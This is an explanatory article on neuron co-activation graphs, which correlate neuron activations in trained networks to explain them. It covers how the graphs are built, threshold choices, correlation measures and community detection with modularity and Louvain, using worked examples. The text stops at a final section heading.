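# Neuron co-activation graphs: using graph metrics to explain deep neural networks

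## What a co-activation graph is and what it is meant to explain

A neuron co-activation graph represents a trained artificial neural network. Each node stands for one neuron, and an edge joins two neurons whose activity tends to rise and fall together as the network processes a collection of inputs. Researchers build these graphs to help explain how a network reaches its outputs, which nobody can work out by reading its millions of learned numbers. With a graph, they can use well-tested tools from network science to find groups, hubs and other patterns. Horta and Mileo (2019) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Towards explaining deep neural networks through graph analysis*, and others have since applied it to other kinds of network.

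### Networks and graphs

An artificial neural network is a large function that consists of many small ones, the neurons (or units). A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

$$a = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation for that input. A common choice for $\varphi$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron may output zero for most inputs and a large number for a few.

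Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and in the simplest design each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron for each output class ("dog", "truck"), and the class with the highest activation is the prediction. During training, a program runs many labelled examples through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still change with each new input.

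Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, whose neurons are filters. A filter slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, producing a map of numbers. Co-activation studies count the filter as one neuron and average its map into a single activation. Horta (2023) recounts in his Dublin City University doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis*, that filters near the input tend to respond to dots and lines, and later ones to objects and complex shapes.

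A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. Edges may have a direction, and they may have a weight, a number for the strength of the connection. These edge weights are generally different from a neural network's learned weights. In a co-activation graph, the edges have no direction and their weights are correlations between activations. A weight is close to 1 when two activations rise and fall together over the inputs, close to 0 when they show no steady relation, and negative when one falls as the other rises. Researchers usually drop the edges below some threshold. The output classes are also nodes, and they are the only ones whose meaning is clear from the start. An edge with a positive weight between a filter and the class "truck" means that the filter tends to be more active on images for which the truck output is high.

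### Global and local explanations

Horta's method is post-hoc, meaning that it analyzes a network that has already been trained and does not alter the training. Post-hoc explanations can be global or local. A global explanation describes how a network behaves over all its inputs. Suppose a network sorts small photographs into six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The claim that it handles the animals largely with one group of neurons and the vehicles with another would be a global explanation, if someone could show it to be true. A local explanation describes why the network gave one particular output. If a classifier of bird species labels a photograph of a black-footed albatross "blue jay", a local explanation identifies what in the photograph led to the error. Local explanations are usually heat maps that mark the most influential pixels. Horta objects that a person has to interpret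 these maps one at a time, which limits how many cases anyone can examine and introduces the viewer's bias. He proposes using graph algorithms to automate part of the work.

A co-activation graph can only explain a network globally, across many inputs, because its edges are correlations between neurons' activations. A single image gives one activation per neuron, which isn't enough to compute a correlation. Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, had the same problem when they weighted edges by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, because it is also an average over samples. To explain single images, they had to estimate a separate value for each sample instead of averaging. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified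 and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, keep the correlations but compute them only over a chosen set of situations, and call the result a semi-global explanation.

### The wiring diagram and its limits

A neural network is already a kind of graph, with neurons as nodes and learned weights as edges. *Deep learning systems as complex networks* (Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis, 2018) studies this structural graph in a deep belief network, an older type of network that learns the statistics of its inputs without labels. The network was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has 784 input neurons, one per pixel, and three further layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons, with about 1.6 million connections.

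When the graph's edges are the network's own connections, every neuron in the first layer after the input has 1,284 edges, 784 to the inputs and 500 to the next layer, whatever the network has learned. The graph also has no triangles, because any two neighbours of a neuron are either in the same layer or two layers apart, and neither kind of pair is connected. The clustering coefficient, which is the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are themselves joined, is therefore zero everywhere. Methods that search for communities (groups of nodes with unusually strong ties among themselves) run into a related problem. They compare the graph with a randomised one in which any two nodes could have an edge, but the network's design ruled out most of those edges before training began.

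In an ordinary classifier the edges also have a direction, from input to output, and no path returns to its starting point. *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (2020) lists these constraints as a reason why tools for general graphs are hard to apply, and proposes another representation, the relational graph, for studying how a network's structure affects its accuracy. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022) add in *Functional Network* that the structural graph is the same whatever data the network processes, so it cannot by itself explain why a network performs well on one data set and badly on another. This seems to me the most serious objection to using the structural graph for explanation.

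Horta's claim that the layered, acyclic topology "would prevent the discovery of meaningful insights" is too strong. Even if the number of connections doesn't differ from neuron to neuron, their strengths do after training, and Davis and colleagues found communities and central nodes in graphs whose edges ran only between consecutive layers. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) take an intermediate approach in *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory*. They also object that the classic weight-based measures ignore the effect of the input data, but they keep the wiring and extend the measures with samples from the training distribution. The remaining objections to the structural graph are that many standard tools need adapting to layers and that weights without inputs describe the network only partly. Its advantage is that its edges are operations the network actually carries out,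 unlike the edges of a co-activation graph.

### The loan from neuroscience

Neuroscientists had worked for years with a second kind of graph, the functional graph. To build one, they record the activity of brain regions over time with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), compute the statistical dependence between the activity of each pair of regions, and connect the pairs with strong dependence. The edges may link regions that have no direct anatomical connection. Horta argues that such graphs are worth building where a system has no explicit connections or where its connections explain little, and he puts image networks in the latter group.

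The idea carries over to an artificial network when the images in a data set replace the moments of a brain scan. Researchers run the images through the network, record every neuron's activation for each image, and correlate these records between neurons. Edges can now join neurons in the same layer or in layers far apart, so triangles and communities become possible. Zhang and colleagues did the same for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole preceding layer. Their graph contains only the hidden neurons (those between input and output), whereas Horta and Mileo's also includes the output classes, which link the other neurons to categories a person can name.

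Researchers disagree somewhat about how closely deep networks resemble brains. Zhang and colleagues found that their graphs were small-world networks, with tight local clustering and short paths between distant nodes, and took this as a sign that deep networks and brains have a similar functional organisation. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop paper on network neuroscience and transformers (the architecture behind current language models), limits the parallel to the methods used to study them and states that transformers are not brains. This weaker claim is safer, because many systems that are nothing like brains also have short paths and tight clusters.

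Artificial neural networks are easier to study than human brains because researchers can inspect all their connections, and can switch off chosen neurons and repeat the same experiment a thousand times. Researchers therefore don't have to rely on correlations alone. If they suspect that a group of neurons matters, they can disable it and measure the change in the output, a test known as ablation.

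### The founding hypothesis

Horta and Mileo's idea assumes that the correlations between activations reflect what the network has learned. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) call this their key hypothesis in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*. The thesis divides it into two claims. The first is that statistical dependencies among neurons capture the knowledge in a network. The second is that applying graph methods to those dependencies gives insight into how the network works. The second could fail even if the first holds, for example if the graph contained the right information but communities and centrality scores (measures of how important a node is) extracted it poorly.

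The hypothesis is plausible because training raises the "truck" output on pictures of trucks and lowers it on other pictures. The output layer can do this only by using earlier neurons that respond differently to trucks, and those neurons will usually correlate with the truck output. The correlations must therefore reflect some of what the network has learned.

Correlations between neurons can also come from the images themselves. Wheels and asphalt often appear together in photographs, so a filter that responds to wheels will correlate with one that responds to asphalt, even if no later neuron combines them. This is clearest for two hidden neurons in the same layer of an ordinary feedforward network, where activations pass only from earlier layers to later ones. Neither neuron can affect the other while the network processes an image, so an edge between them can only come from what they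 both receive. These same-layer edges are what the co-activation graph adds to the wiring diagram. They may still be informative, because they can identify neurons that respond to the same thing, but they do not show a step in the computation.

Even in an untrained network with random weights, some neurons' activations will be correlated, because all the filters compute weighted sums of the same pixels. A pattern can therefore be attributed to learning only if it is absent or weaker before training. Horta makes one such comparison, using an untrained image classifier. Comparing a co-activation graph with a random graph is also useful. *ConwayNet* (2026) does this for a small MNIST network, adding the links between neurons one at a time, strongest correlation first. The largest connected set of neurons grew almost as it would in a random graph, but clustering was about six times the random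 level. Because the result can depend so much on the measure, a claim that a co-activation graph "has structure" means little unless the measure is specified.

Finally, the graph depends on the inputs. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because differences between graphs from different data sets can help explain differences in performance. But it also means that a change in the graph may come from the pictures rather than the network.

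### How the method developed

The work from 2018 and 2019 that preceded the co-activation graph kept to the network's layer structure. Testolin and colleagues studied learned weights. Davis and colleagues replaced the weights with mutual information and tested their graphs on very small problems, such as sorting iris flowers into three species and telling genuine banknotes from forged ones. In one of the iris networks, only three of the five neurons in the last hidden layer were central, because the other two had activations of zero.

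Horta and Mileo presented their graph at a workshop in Linz in August 2019, with two initial experiments in image classification. They used it to find the neurons that mattered most for each class and to detect groups of similar classes, and added heat maps of the input regions that activate each hidden neuron. The 2021 journal paper formally defined the graph, repeated the search for communities on MobileNetV2, a much deeper image network, and added an analysis of central neurons. Its stated weaknesses are that the choice of threshold biases the results and that averaging a filter's map discards information about where in the image the filter responded. In the same year, Selani and Tiddi applied the method to autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, which they used to detect anomalies. Horta's thesis then extracted hierarchies of classes from the graph and connected it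 to outside knowledge bases to write short textual explanations of individual mistakes.

In 2025, Gross and Spieker extended co-activation graphs to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. The inputs have no class labels, so they used a model checker, a program that verifies properties of a system exactly, to list the situations that the trained network can reach and for which a chosen safety property holds. They then compared graphs built from those situations with graphs built from other situations. Weil, Horta and colleagues (2025) extended the method to transformers that classify text, building graphs from their layers, in *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*.

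This work leaves two questions. The first is which measures of the whole graph reflect something the network has learned and would differ on an untrained network or a randomised graph. The second is what the neighbourhood of a neuron or class (the nodes within a few edges of it) can contribute to explaining a single prediction, given that the graph is the same for every image the network classifies.

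## Building the graph from recorded activations

Before computing any graph measure, researchers must choose which inputs to run, how to reduce a filter's output to one number, which correlation to use and which edges to drop. Every result from a co-activation graph depends on these choices. Horta and colleagues divide the procedure into recording activations, correlating them and building the graph.

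### Recording one number per neuron

The procedure first runs each of $n$ sample inputs through a trained network with $N$ neurons and records every neuron's activation. This gives a table with $n$ rows and $N$ columns, in which each column holds one neuron's activations over the whole sample. The rest of the procedure uses only this table, not the learned weights or the order of the layers.

Horta and colleagues took their inputs from the test set, whose images were not used in training. Each of their three test sets has 10,000 images, but they don't state how many they used. *ConwayNet* uses 1,000 test images, while *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (2025) builds its graph from training images. Networks usually perform better on images they were trained on, so training and test images may produce different graphs.

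A neuron in a dense layer outputs one number per input, which goes straight into the table. A convolutional filter outputs a map of $H \times W$ numbers, one for each position in the image, and Horta and colleagues reduce the map to its average:

$$a = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p=1}^{H}\sum_{q=1}^{W} z_{pq}$$

This method, average pooling, loses the position of the response and can give a strong local response the same value as a weak widespread one. Suppose a filter's map has 64 positions. The average is 0.1 whether the filter responds with 6.4 at one position and 0 elsewhere, or with 0.1 everywhere, although the first map probably marks an object and the second may be background noise. *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* lists two alternatives that separate these cases. Max pooling keeps the largest value (6.4 against 0.1), and the global norm takes the square root of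 the summed squares (6.4 against 0.8).

In his thesis, Horta argues that averaging a map loses little because most of its values are zero after the ReLU. But averaging a map of mostly zeros hides a single strong response, so his argument holds better for information about position than about strength. As a remedy, he proposes giving each filter several nodes, one per region of the image. Four regions per filter would mean four times as many nodes and about sixteen times as many pairs to correlate.

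The researcher also decides which neurons to record. MobileNetV2 consists largely of blocks of several consecutive convolutions. Horta and colleagues recorded only the last convolution in each block because it produces the block's output. In a transformer, the researcher must similarly decide which internal values count as neurons.

### Correlating every pair

The second step compares the columns of the table two at a time. Horta and colleagues use the Spearman correlation, which replaces each activation by its rank within its own column and then measures how well the ranks match. If no two values in a column are equal, the formula is

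$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two neurons' ranks on input $i$. Here is the calculation for two neurons and five inputs:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, activation | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| First neuron, rank | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Second neuron, activation | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Second neuron, rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
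| Difference $d$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The two neurons order the inputs almost identically, and the edge between them gets the weight 0.9. ReLU neurons often output zero for many inputs, which creates ties in the ranking. The short formula no longer applies when there are ties, so the program gives tied values their average rank and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

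The Pearson correlation uses the activations themselves and measures how close their relation is to a straight line. On these five inputs it is also 0.90. If the second neuron's largest activation were 90 instead of 9, the ranks would not change and Spearman would stay at 0.9, but Pearson would fall to 0.75. Horta and colleagues chose Spearman because they didn't expect the relations between neurons to be linear. This is sensible in a network built from nonlinear functions, and Spearman is also less affected by a few extreme activations. But Spearman works well only when the relation runs in one direction. If one neuron is most active when another is at a middling level, Spearman can be near zero even though knowing either activation would tell us a lot about the other.

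Mutual information also detects such relations. *Combining network topology and information theory to construct representative brain networks* (Luppi and Stamatakis, 2021) defines it as $I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$, where the entropy $H$ measures how uncertain a variable is. If we split each neuron's recorded values above into the two highest and the three lowest, both neurons are high on the same inputs, so their mutual information is 0.97 bits, the maximum for such a split.

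Mutual information has two drawbacks. It is never negative, so a pair of neurons where one is always high when the other is low can have as much mutual information as a pair that are always high together. It also has to be estimated, because activations are continuous, and Davis and colleagues used three different estimators. Its values are also on a different scale from correlations. Luppi and Stamatakis divided all their values by the largest one to bring them between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.3 on that scale is not comparable to a correlation of 0.3.

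A cruder measure counts how often two neurons are active together. Mostafa and Mondal (2021) do this for one fully connected layer at a time in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*. For each class, they select the neurons with the highest average activation. For each pair of selected neurons, they compute the share of the class's images on which both neurons exceed their own averages for that class, then add up these shares over the classes. If the five inputs above formed one class, both neurons would exceed their averages on inputs 4 and 5, giving a weight of 0.4.

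Even unrelated neurons can have a positive weight under this measure. If two such neurons each exceed their average on half the images, they will do so together on a quarter of them, which gives a weight of 0.25. A pair selected for many classes therefore accumulates a large weight even if the two neurons vary independently within every class.

The table below gives each measure's value for the five inputs, and for the same inputs with the 9 replaced by 90.

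| Measure | Original | With 90 | Neurons that oppose each other get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.90 | 0.90 | a negative weight |
| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | 0.75 | a negative weight |
| Mutual information (two highest, three lowest) | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | a positive weight |
| Co-firing above the average | 0.40 | 0.20 | a weight near zero |

### Dropping edges and storing the graph

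Correlating every pair produces a graph with edges between nearly all nodes, which would be slow to analyze and impossible to draw. Horta and colleagues therefore keep only edges with a correlation of at least 0.3. They store the result in Neo4j, a graph database, where a researcher can search, for example, for the neurons with the strongest edges to the class "truck".

They found the value 0.3 by trial and offer no systematic rule for choosing it. They wanted to keep only clearly positive correlations without splitting the graph into separate pieces, and Horta adds that a higher threshold would have cut some output classes off from others. The review *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method, which takes the highest threshold at which all or nearly all nodes remain connected. Both methods have the weakness that a few poorly connected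 nodes can set the threshold for the whole graph. And since the researchers chose the threshold to keep the graph in one piece, its being in one piece is not evidence about the network. If animals and vehicles separated at 0.35, that might be worth reporting.

For MobileNetV2 and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the procedure gave a graph with 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges. The edges connect about 2.3% of the roughly 8 million possible pairs of nodes ($4{,}012 \times 4{,}011 / 2$), and the average node has about 92 edges.

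The number of neuron pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and storing their correlations at four bytes each would take two terabytes. To reduce storage, *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes Pearson correlations from sums accumulated over small batches of inputs, keeps only the strongest few neighbours of each neuron, and saves full tables only for layers with at most 512 units. Spearman correlations are harder to compute in batches because each activation's final rank depends on all the inputs. Unlike a threshold, keeping a fixed number of neighbours retains weak correlations for neurons that have no strong ones, and discards most of the strong correlations of neurons that have hundreds.

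The threshold of 0.3 also removes every negative correlation, however strong. Horta removes them because many graph algorithms don't accept negative weights, including the two he relies on most. PageRank scores nodes by having each one pass its importance to its neighbours in proportion to the edge weights, and a node can't pass on a negative share. Louvain, which finds communities, uses the total weight of each node's edges to calculate how much weight would fall inside a group by chance. A node with edges of 0.5 and −0.5 has a total of zero, the same as a node with no edges.

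Removing the negative edges is convenient, but it discards evidence against a class, which is as much a part of the computation as evidence for it. For example, a network can lower its "truck" output when a filter for fur is active by giving that filter a negative weight. Once the negative edges are gone, the fur filter has no edge to "truck", just like a filter that has no bearing on trucks. The graph can help explain why the network answered "dog", but it doesn't show which filters lowered the "truck" output.

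Researchers have handled negative correlations in several ways. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) takes the absolute value of each correlation, which preserves its strength but not its sign. This may be worse for finding communities than dropping the edge, since the fur filter would now have a strong tie to "truck" and could end up in the same group. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* keeps the sign and labels pairs as synergistic, antagonistic or independent. Masuda and colleagues point out that negative edges can help to find communities, because they should run between groups rather than inside them, and that some algorithms use them this way. They also say that there are still few tools for graphs with both signs. Brain researchers have another reason to drop negative edges, which is that their meaning is not fully understood.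 That reason is weaker in artificial networks, where a researcher can check whether the learned weight between two connected neurons is negative.

### A six-node example

A very small graph will help to show how the measures work. It has four hidden neurons, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and two output classes, $X$ and $Y$. After a threshold of 0.3, seven edges remain:

| Edge | Weight |
|---|---|
| $a$–$b$ | 0.8 |
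| $a$–$X$ | 0.7 |
| $b$–$X$ | 0.6 |
| $c$–$d$ | 0.8 |
| $c$–$Y$ | 0.7 |
| $d$–$Y$ | 0.6 |
| $b$–$c$ | 0.4 |

The other eight of the fifteen pairs had correlations below 0.3, some negative. The graph consists of two triangles, $a$, $b$, $X$ and $c$, $d$, $Y$, joined by a weaker edge between $b$ and $c$.

A threshold of 0.5 would remove $b$–$c$ and split the graph in two, leaving no path from $X$ to $Y$. A threshold of 0.65 would also remove $b$–$X$ and $d$–$Y$, breaking both triangles. Although the correlations are the same in all three cases, someone who saw only the graph for 0.5 might conclude that the network handles the two classes separately, while someone who saw only the one for 0.3 might single out $b$ and $c$ as the link between them.

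### Fixed and proportional thresholds

Neuroscientists have argued about thresholds for years, because they compare graphs from many people. A fixed (or absolute) threshold keeps every correlation above a chosen value, while a proportional threshold keeps a chosen share of the strongest correlations, such as the top 10%. The choice matters when comparing graphs, but not for a single graph, since every fixed threshold corresponds to some share. For example, Horta and colleagues would have got the same CIFAR-10 graph by keeping the top 2.3% of correlations.

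With a fixed threshold, a person with weaker correlations overall gets a graph with fewer edges. Masuda and colleagues explain that a dense graph generally has shorter paths and more clustering than a sparse one, so a study may report that patients have less "small-world" brains when the only difference is that their correlations are weaker. In *Connectome disruptions after hypoxic-ischaemic injury associate with consciousness disorder severity*, graphs built with a fixed threshold of 0.10 were visibly sparser for patients with brain injury than for healthy controls, so the researchers repeated their analysis keeping the strongest 8% of edges in each person's graph.

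A proportional threshold has the opposite problem. If a person's correlations are weak, filling the quota can mean keeping edges that are noise. It also gives everyone the same number of edges, even though overall correlation may be what distinguishes the groups. Hallquist and Hillary (2018), in *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders*, reviewed 106 studies. The problems they identified included the widespread practice of equalising the number of connections and large differences in how studies defined an edge.

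Neither kind of threshold has an agreed value, and the choice can change a result. In *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters*, Adamovich, Zakharov and colleagues (2022) varied the proportional threshold on 146 recordings of brain activity and found that whole-graph measures changed significantly, enough to lead to different conclusions. *Altered functional connectivity of the hippocampus in cortico-subcortical networks* cites earlier reports that changing the threshold can even reverse the sign of a difference between patients and controls. The usual precaution is to repeat the analysis over a range of thresholds. For example, *Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback Susceptibility* uses the strongest 15% of edges for its main results and repeats them at other densities from 10% to 25%.

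Luppi and Stamatakis compared twelve filtering schemes on scans of 100 people, including fixed thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They looked for the scheme whose graphs were closest, on average, to those from other ways of processing the same scans. The best scheme leaves each node with about three edges, far fewer than the 92 in the CIFAR-10 graph. However, this only tests whether different methods produce similar graphs, which could all be wrong in the same way. *Graph Analysis and Modularity of Brain Functional Connectivity Networks* uses a stricter test, measuring how well an algorithm recovers known communities in artificial graphs at each threshold. Researchers could do the same for co-activation graphs.

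Applying a threshold to the graph reduces noise and computation and makes the graph easier to read. Brain researchers also use thresholds because the brain's anatomical connections are sparse, so a graph in which all regions connect is biologically implausible. That reason does not apply to the fully connected layers of an artificial network.

Studies of artificial networks have used both fixed and proportional thresholds. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) applies one fixed threshold throughout training, and reports that an extensive graph forms soon after training begins and later becomes smaller and more compact. A proportional threshold would have concealed this growth and decline because it keeps the number of edges constant. *ConwayNet* compares different networks at the same number of links per neuron, so that differences in density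 alone can't explain differences in clustering. Both choices suit their studies, but Horta's comparison of a trained with an untrained network uses a fixed threshold, and would be more convincing if he repeated it at equal density.

### How many inputs are enough

Even if two neurons have no relation at all, their correlation over a finite sample will rarely be exactly zero. For unrelated neurons the Spearman correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of

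$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

Masuda and colleagues give nearly the same standard deviation for Pearson correlations, $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, after a transformation that hardly alters small correlations. With 10,000 inputs, this is 0.01, so an edge of 0.3 is thirty standard deviations from zero and cannot plausibly be due to chance. Only pairs whose true correlation is very close to 0.3 could fall on either side of the threshold.

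With 12 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.30, the same as the threshold, so about one unrelated pair in six would exceed 0.3 by chance. In a network the size of Horta's MobileNetV2, that would produce about 1.3 million false edges, seven times the number of edges in the whole CIFAR-10 graph. A threshold of 0.3 that is safe in one study can therefore be useless in another, which matters for any graph built from a small, special set of inputs.

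Even in a large sample, correlations can be unreliable for neurons that are rarely active. If two filters are each active on only two of 10,000 images and share one of them, their correlation is about 0.5, based on that single image. For a neuron that is never active, the correlation is undefined, because its activation is constant and the formula divides zero by zero. *ConwayNet* leaves out neurons that don't respond to the input, which deals with the second case but not the first. Requiring each neuron to be active on a minimum number of inputs would deal with both.

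### What one correlation mixes together

With enough inputs, an edge shows that two activations vary together, but its value doesn't show why. One neuron may feed the other through a large learned weight. The two may share a cause, either in the images, as with wheels and asphalt, or in an earlier neuron that feeds both. Or one neuron may affect a second, which affects a third, so that the first and third correlate without a direct connection.

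Such indirect edges are hard to avoid because strong correlations are transitive. If one neuron correlates at 0.9 with each of two others, those two must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. Masuda and colleagues give a milder example, in which two nodes do not interact but correlate at 0.7 and 0.6 with a third node, and therefore at 0.4 with each other. Horta's threshold of 0.3 would keep this indirect edge. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would remove it, but would also remove any direct edges with weights of only 0.3 or 0.4. Indirect edges also create triangles. Masuda and colleagues warn that even graphs made by thresholding correlations of purely random data show high clustering, so a large number of triangles in a co-activation graph is weak evidence of organisation.

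Partial correlation is the standard remedy. It measures what is left of the relation between two neurons after subtracting whatever a third can predict linearly:

$$\rho_{ij\cdot k} = \frac{\rho_{ij} - \rho_{ik}\rho_{jk}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ik}^2)(1-\rho_{jk}^2)}}$$

In the six-node example, $b$ and $X$ have an edge of 0.6. Their correlations with $a$ can account for most of this, because $b$ correlates with $a$ at 0.8 and $a$ with $X$ at 0.7, and $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. With $a$ held constant, the partial correlation of $b$ and $X$ is only 0.09, so the edge would drop out. Holding $b$ constant lowers the edge between $a$ and $X$ only to 0.46.

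Even with a small partial correlation, $b$ may be important for $X$. If $b$ feeds $a$ and $a$ feeds $X$, switching off $b$ would change $X$ considerably, but the partial correlation is small because the whole effect passes through $a$. If $b$ and $a$ merely respond to the same texture, switching off $b$ might not change $X$ at all. The correlations are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an ablation.

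Partial correlation can also create edges between uncorrelated neurons in a layered network. Suppose two hidden neurons are uncorrelated with each other, but each correlates with the score for class $X$ at 0.6 because the output layer adds them up. With that score held constant, their partial correlation is −0.56, because among inputs with the same score, a high value of one neuron tends to go with a low value of the other. The full version of the method holds all other nodes constant, including those in later layers, so this would happen throughout the graph. It would be better to hold only earlier neurons constant, which is possible in an artificial network because the order of its layers is known.

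The full version also needs at least as many inputs as neurons, so 1,000 images would be too few for 4,012 nodes. With 10,000 images, the sampling error would be about 0.013, which is acceptable. But in many classifiers, the class scores, before any final rescaling, are exact weighted sums of the last hidden layer. If the table contains both, the other columns predict each class score perfectly, leaving no variation to correlate. The Pearson version of the calculation then fails for the class scores, which are the nodes whose meaning is clear.

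The mix of classes in the sample has a separate effect. Take two filters that are both more active on trucks than on other images, by two standard deviations, and that vary independently within each group. If trucks make up a share $p$ of the sample, their Pearson correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{4p(1-p)}{1 + 4p(1-p)}$$

In a sample with ten equally common classes, $p$ is 0.1 and the correlation is 0.26, just below Horta's threshold of 0.3 for an edge. The correlation would be 0.5 if trucks were half of the sample and 0.04 if there were a hundred equally common classes, even though the filters behave identically in all three cases. The same threshold is therefore much stricter for a data set with many classes than for one with few, and a researcher can add or remove edges just by changing how many trucks are in the sample.

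CIFAR-10 and the two MNIST-style data sets have classes of equal or nearly equal size, so no class dominates Horta's graphs. For unbalanced data, one can sample the same number of inputs from each class, or compute the correlations within each class and average them. Averaging within classes removes the effect of class size entirely, but it changes what an edge to a class node means. An edge to the "truck" node would connect it to the filters that are most active on the trucks with the highest "truck" scores, rather than to the filters that distinguish trucks from everything else.

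## Finding communities of neurons and classes

The CIFAR-10 graph has 4,012 nodes, too many to interpret by eye. Community detection divides it into groups of closely tied nodes. Because the output classes are nodes too, a community can contain several classes together with the hidden neurons that tend to be active when those classes score high. The classes then suggest what the neurons respond to, and the grouping may show which classes the network treats as similar. But a community detection algorithm will divide almost any graph, so researchers need to score the division and compare the score with a baseline.

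### Modularity

The usual score is modularity. It takes the share of the total edge weight that lies inside communities and subtracts the share expected there by chance:

$$Q = \sum_{C}\left[\frac{w_C}{m} - \left(\frac{s_C}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $w_C$ is the total weight of the edges inside community $C$, $m$ is the total weight of all edges in the graph, and $s_C$ is the sum of the strengths of the community's nodes, where a node's strength is the total weight of its edges. The strengths of all nodes in the graph sum to $2m$ because every edge counts once at each end.

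The subtracted term comes from a null model that keeps every node's strength but places the edges at random. The expected weight between nodes $i$ and $j$ is then $s_is_j/2m$. In the six-node example from the previous section, the edge weights add up to 4.6, and the strengths of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1.5, 1.8 and 1.9. The expected weight between $a$ and $b$ is $1.5 \times 1.8/9.2 = 0.29$, while the actual weight is 0.8. Between $b$ and $c$ the expected weight is 0.37, so the edge of 0.4 that joins the two triangles is barely above the weight expected by chance.

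If each triangle is a community, each has an internal weight of 2.1 and half of the total strength, which gives

$$Q = 2 \times \frac{2.1}{4.6} - 2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.913 - 0.5 \approx 0.41$$

About 91% of the weight is inside the communities, compared with an expected 50% under the null model. $Q$ is 0 if all six nodes are in one community and −0.17 if each node is in its own.

The maximum possible $Q$ depends on the number of communities. With two communities, the null model places at least half of the expected weight inside them, so $Q$ cannot exceed 0.5. The maximum is 0.67 with three communities and 0.9 with ten. A score of 0.41 is therefore high for two communities but would be unimpressive for ten.

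### The Louvain algorithm

Nobody knows a fast way to find the partition with the highest modularity in a large graph, so programs look for one with high modularity instead. Horta and colleagues use the Louvain algorithm, which *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2008) introduced and Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) describe in a review. The algorithm alternates between two phases.

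At the start, every node is its own community. In the first phase, the program visits the nodes in turn, takes each one out of its community, and calculates what $Q$ would gain if the node joined the community of one of its neighbours. *Quantum Community Detection for Data Analysis* (2026) gives the gain as

$$\Delta Q = \frac{1}{m}\left[w_{i,C} - \frac{s_i s_C}{2m}\right]$$

where $w_{i,C}$ is the weight of the edges between node $i$ and community $C$. The node goes where the gain is largest, or back to its old community if no move would improve $Q$. In the six-node graph, $a$ would gain 0.110 by joining $b$ and 0.106 by joining $X$, so it joins $b$. The whole first round looks like this:

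| Node visited | Decision | Gain in Q |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | joins $b$ | 0.110 |
| $b$ | stays with $a$ | 0 |
| $c$ | joins $d$ | 0.111 |
| $d$ | stays with $c$ | 0 |
| $X$ | joins $a$ and $b$ | 0.181 |
| $Y$ | joins $c$ and $d$ | 0.181 |

These gains take $Q$ from −0.17 to 0.41. A further round changes nothing, which ends the first phase.

In the second phase, the program turns each community into a single node. The triangles become two nodes joined by an edge of weight 0.4, and each node gets a loop that stores its internal weight. The program then repeats the first phase on this smaller graph. Merging the two nodes would lower $Q$ by 0.41, so the program stops. On a large graph it usually makes several passes, and the small communities from early passes are nested inside the larger ones from later passes.

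Louvain is fast because each decision needs only a node's own edges and the total strength of the neighbouring communities. However, its result can depend on the order in which it visits the nodes, as *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) points out. Researchers therefore run it several times.

Many programs also have a resolution parameter, $\gamma$, which multiplies the chance term $(s_C/2m)^2$. The standard value is 1. A higher value penalizes large communities more, so the program finds more communities, and they are smaller. In the six-node graph, the triangles merge if $\gamma$ is below about 0.17 and start to break up above about 2.6.

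Some programs reverse this convention. In Gephi, a program for drawing and analysing graphs, raising the resolution gives fewer and larger communities, because the setting corresponds to $1/\gamma$. The reversal makes sense if $\gamma$ is read as the inverse of a time spent exploring the network, as MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013) mention in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, because a longer exploration covers larger regions. Anyone who reports a resolution should therefore also name the program.

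### Other ways to divide the graph

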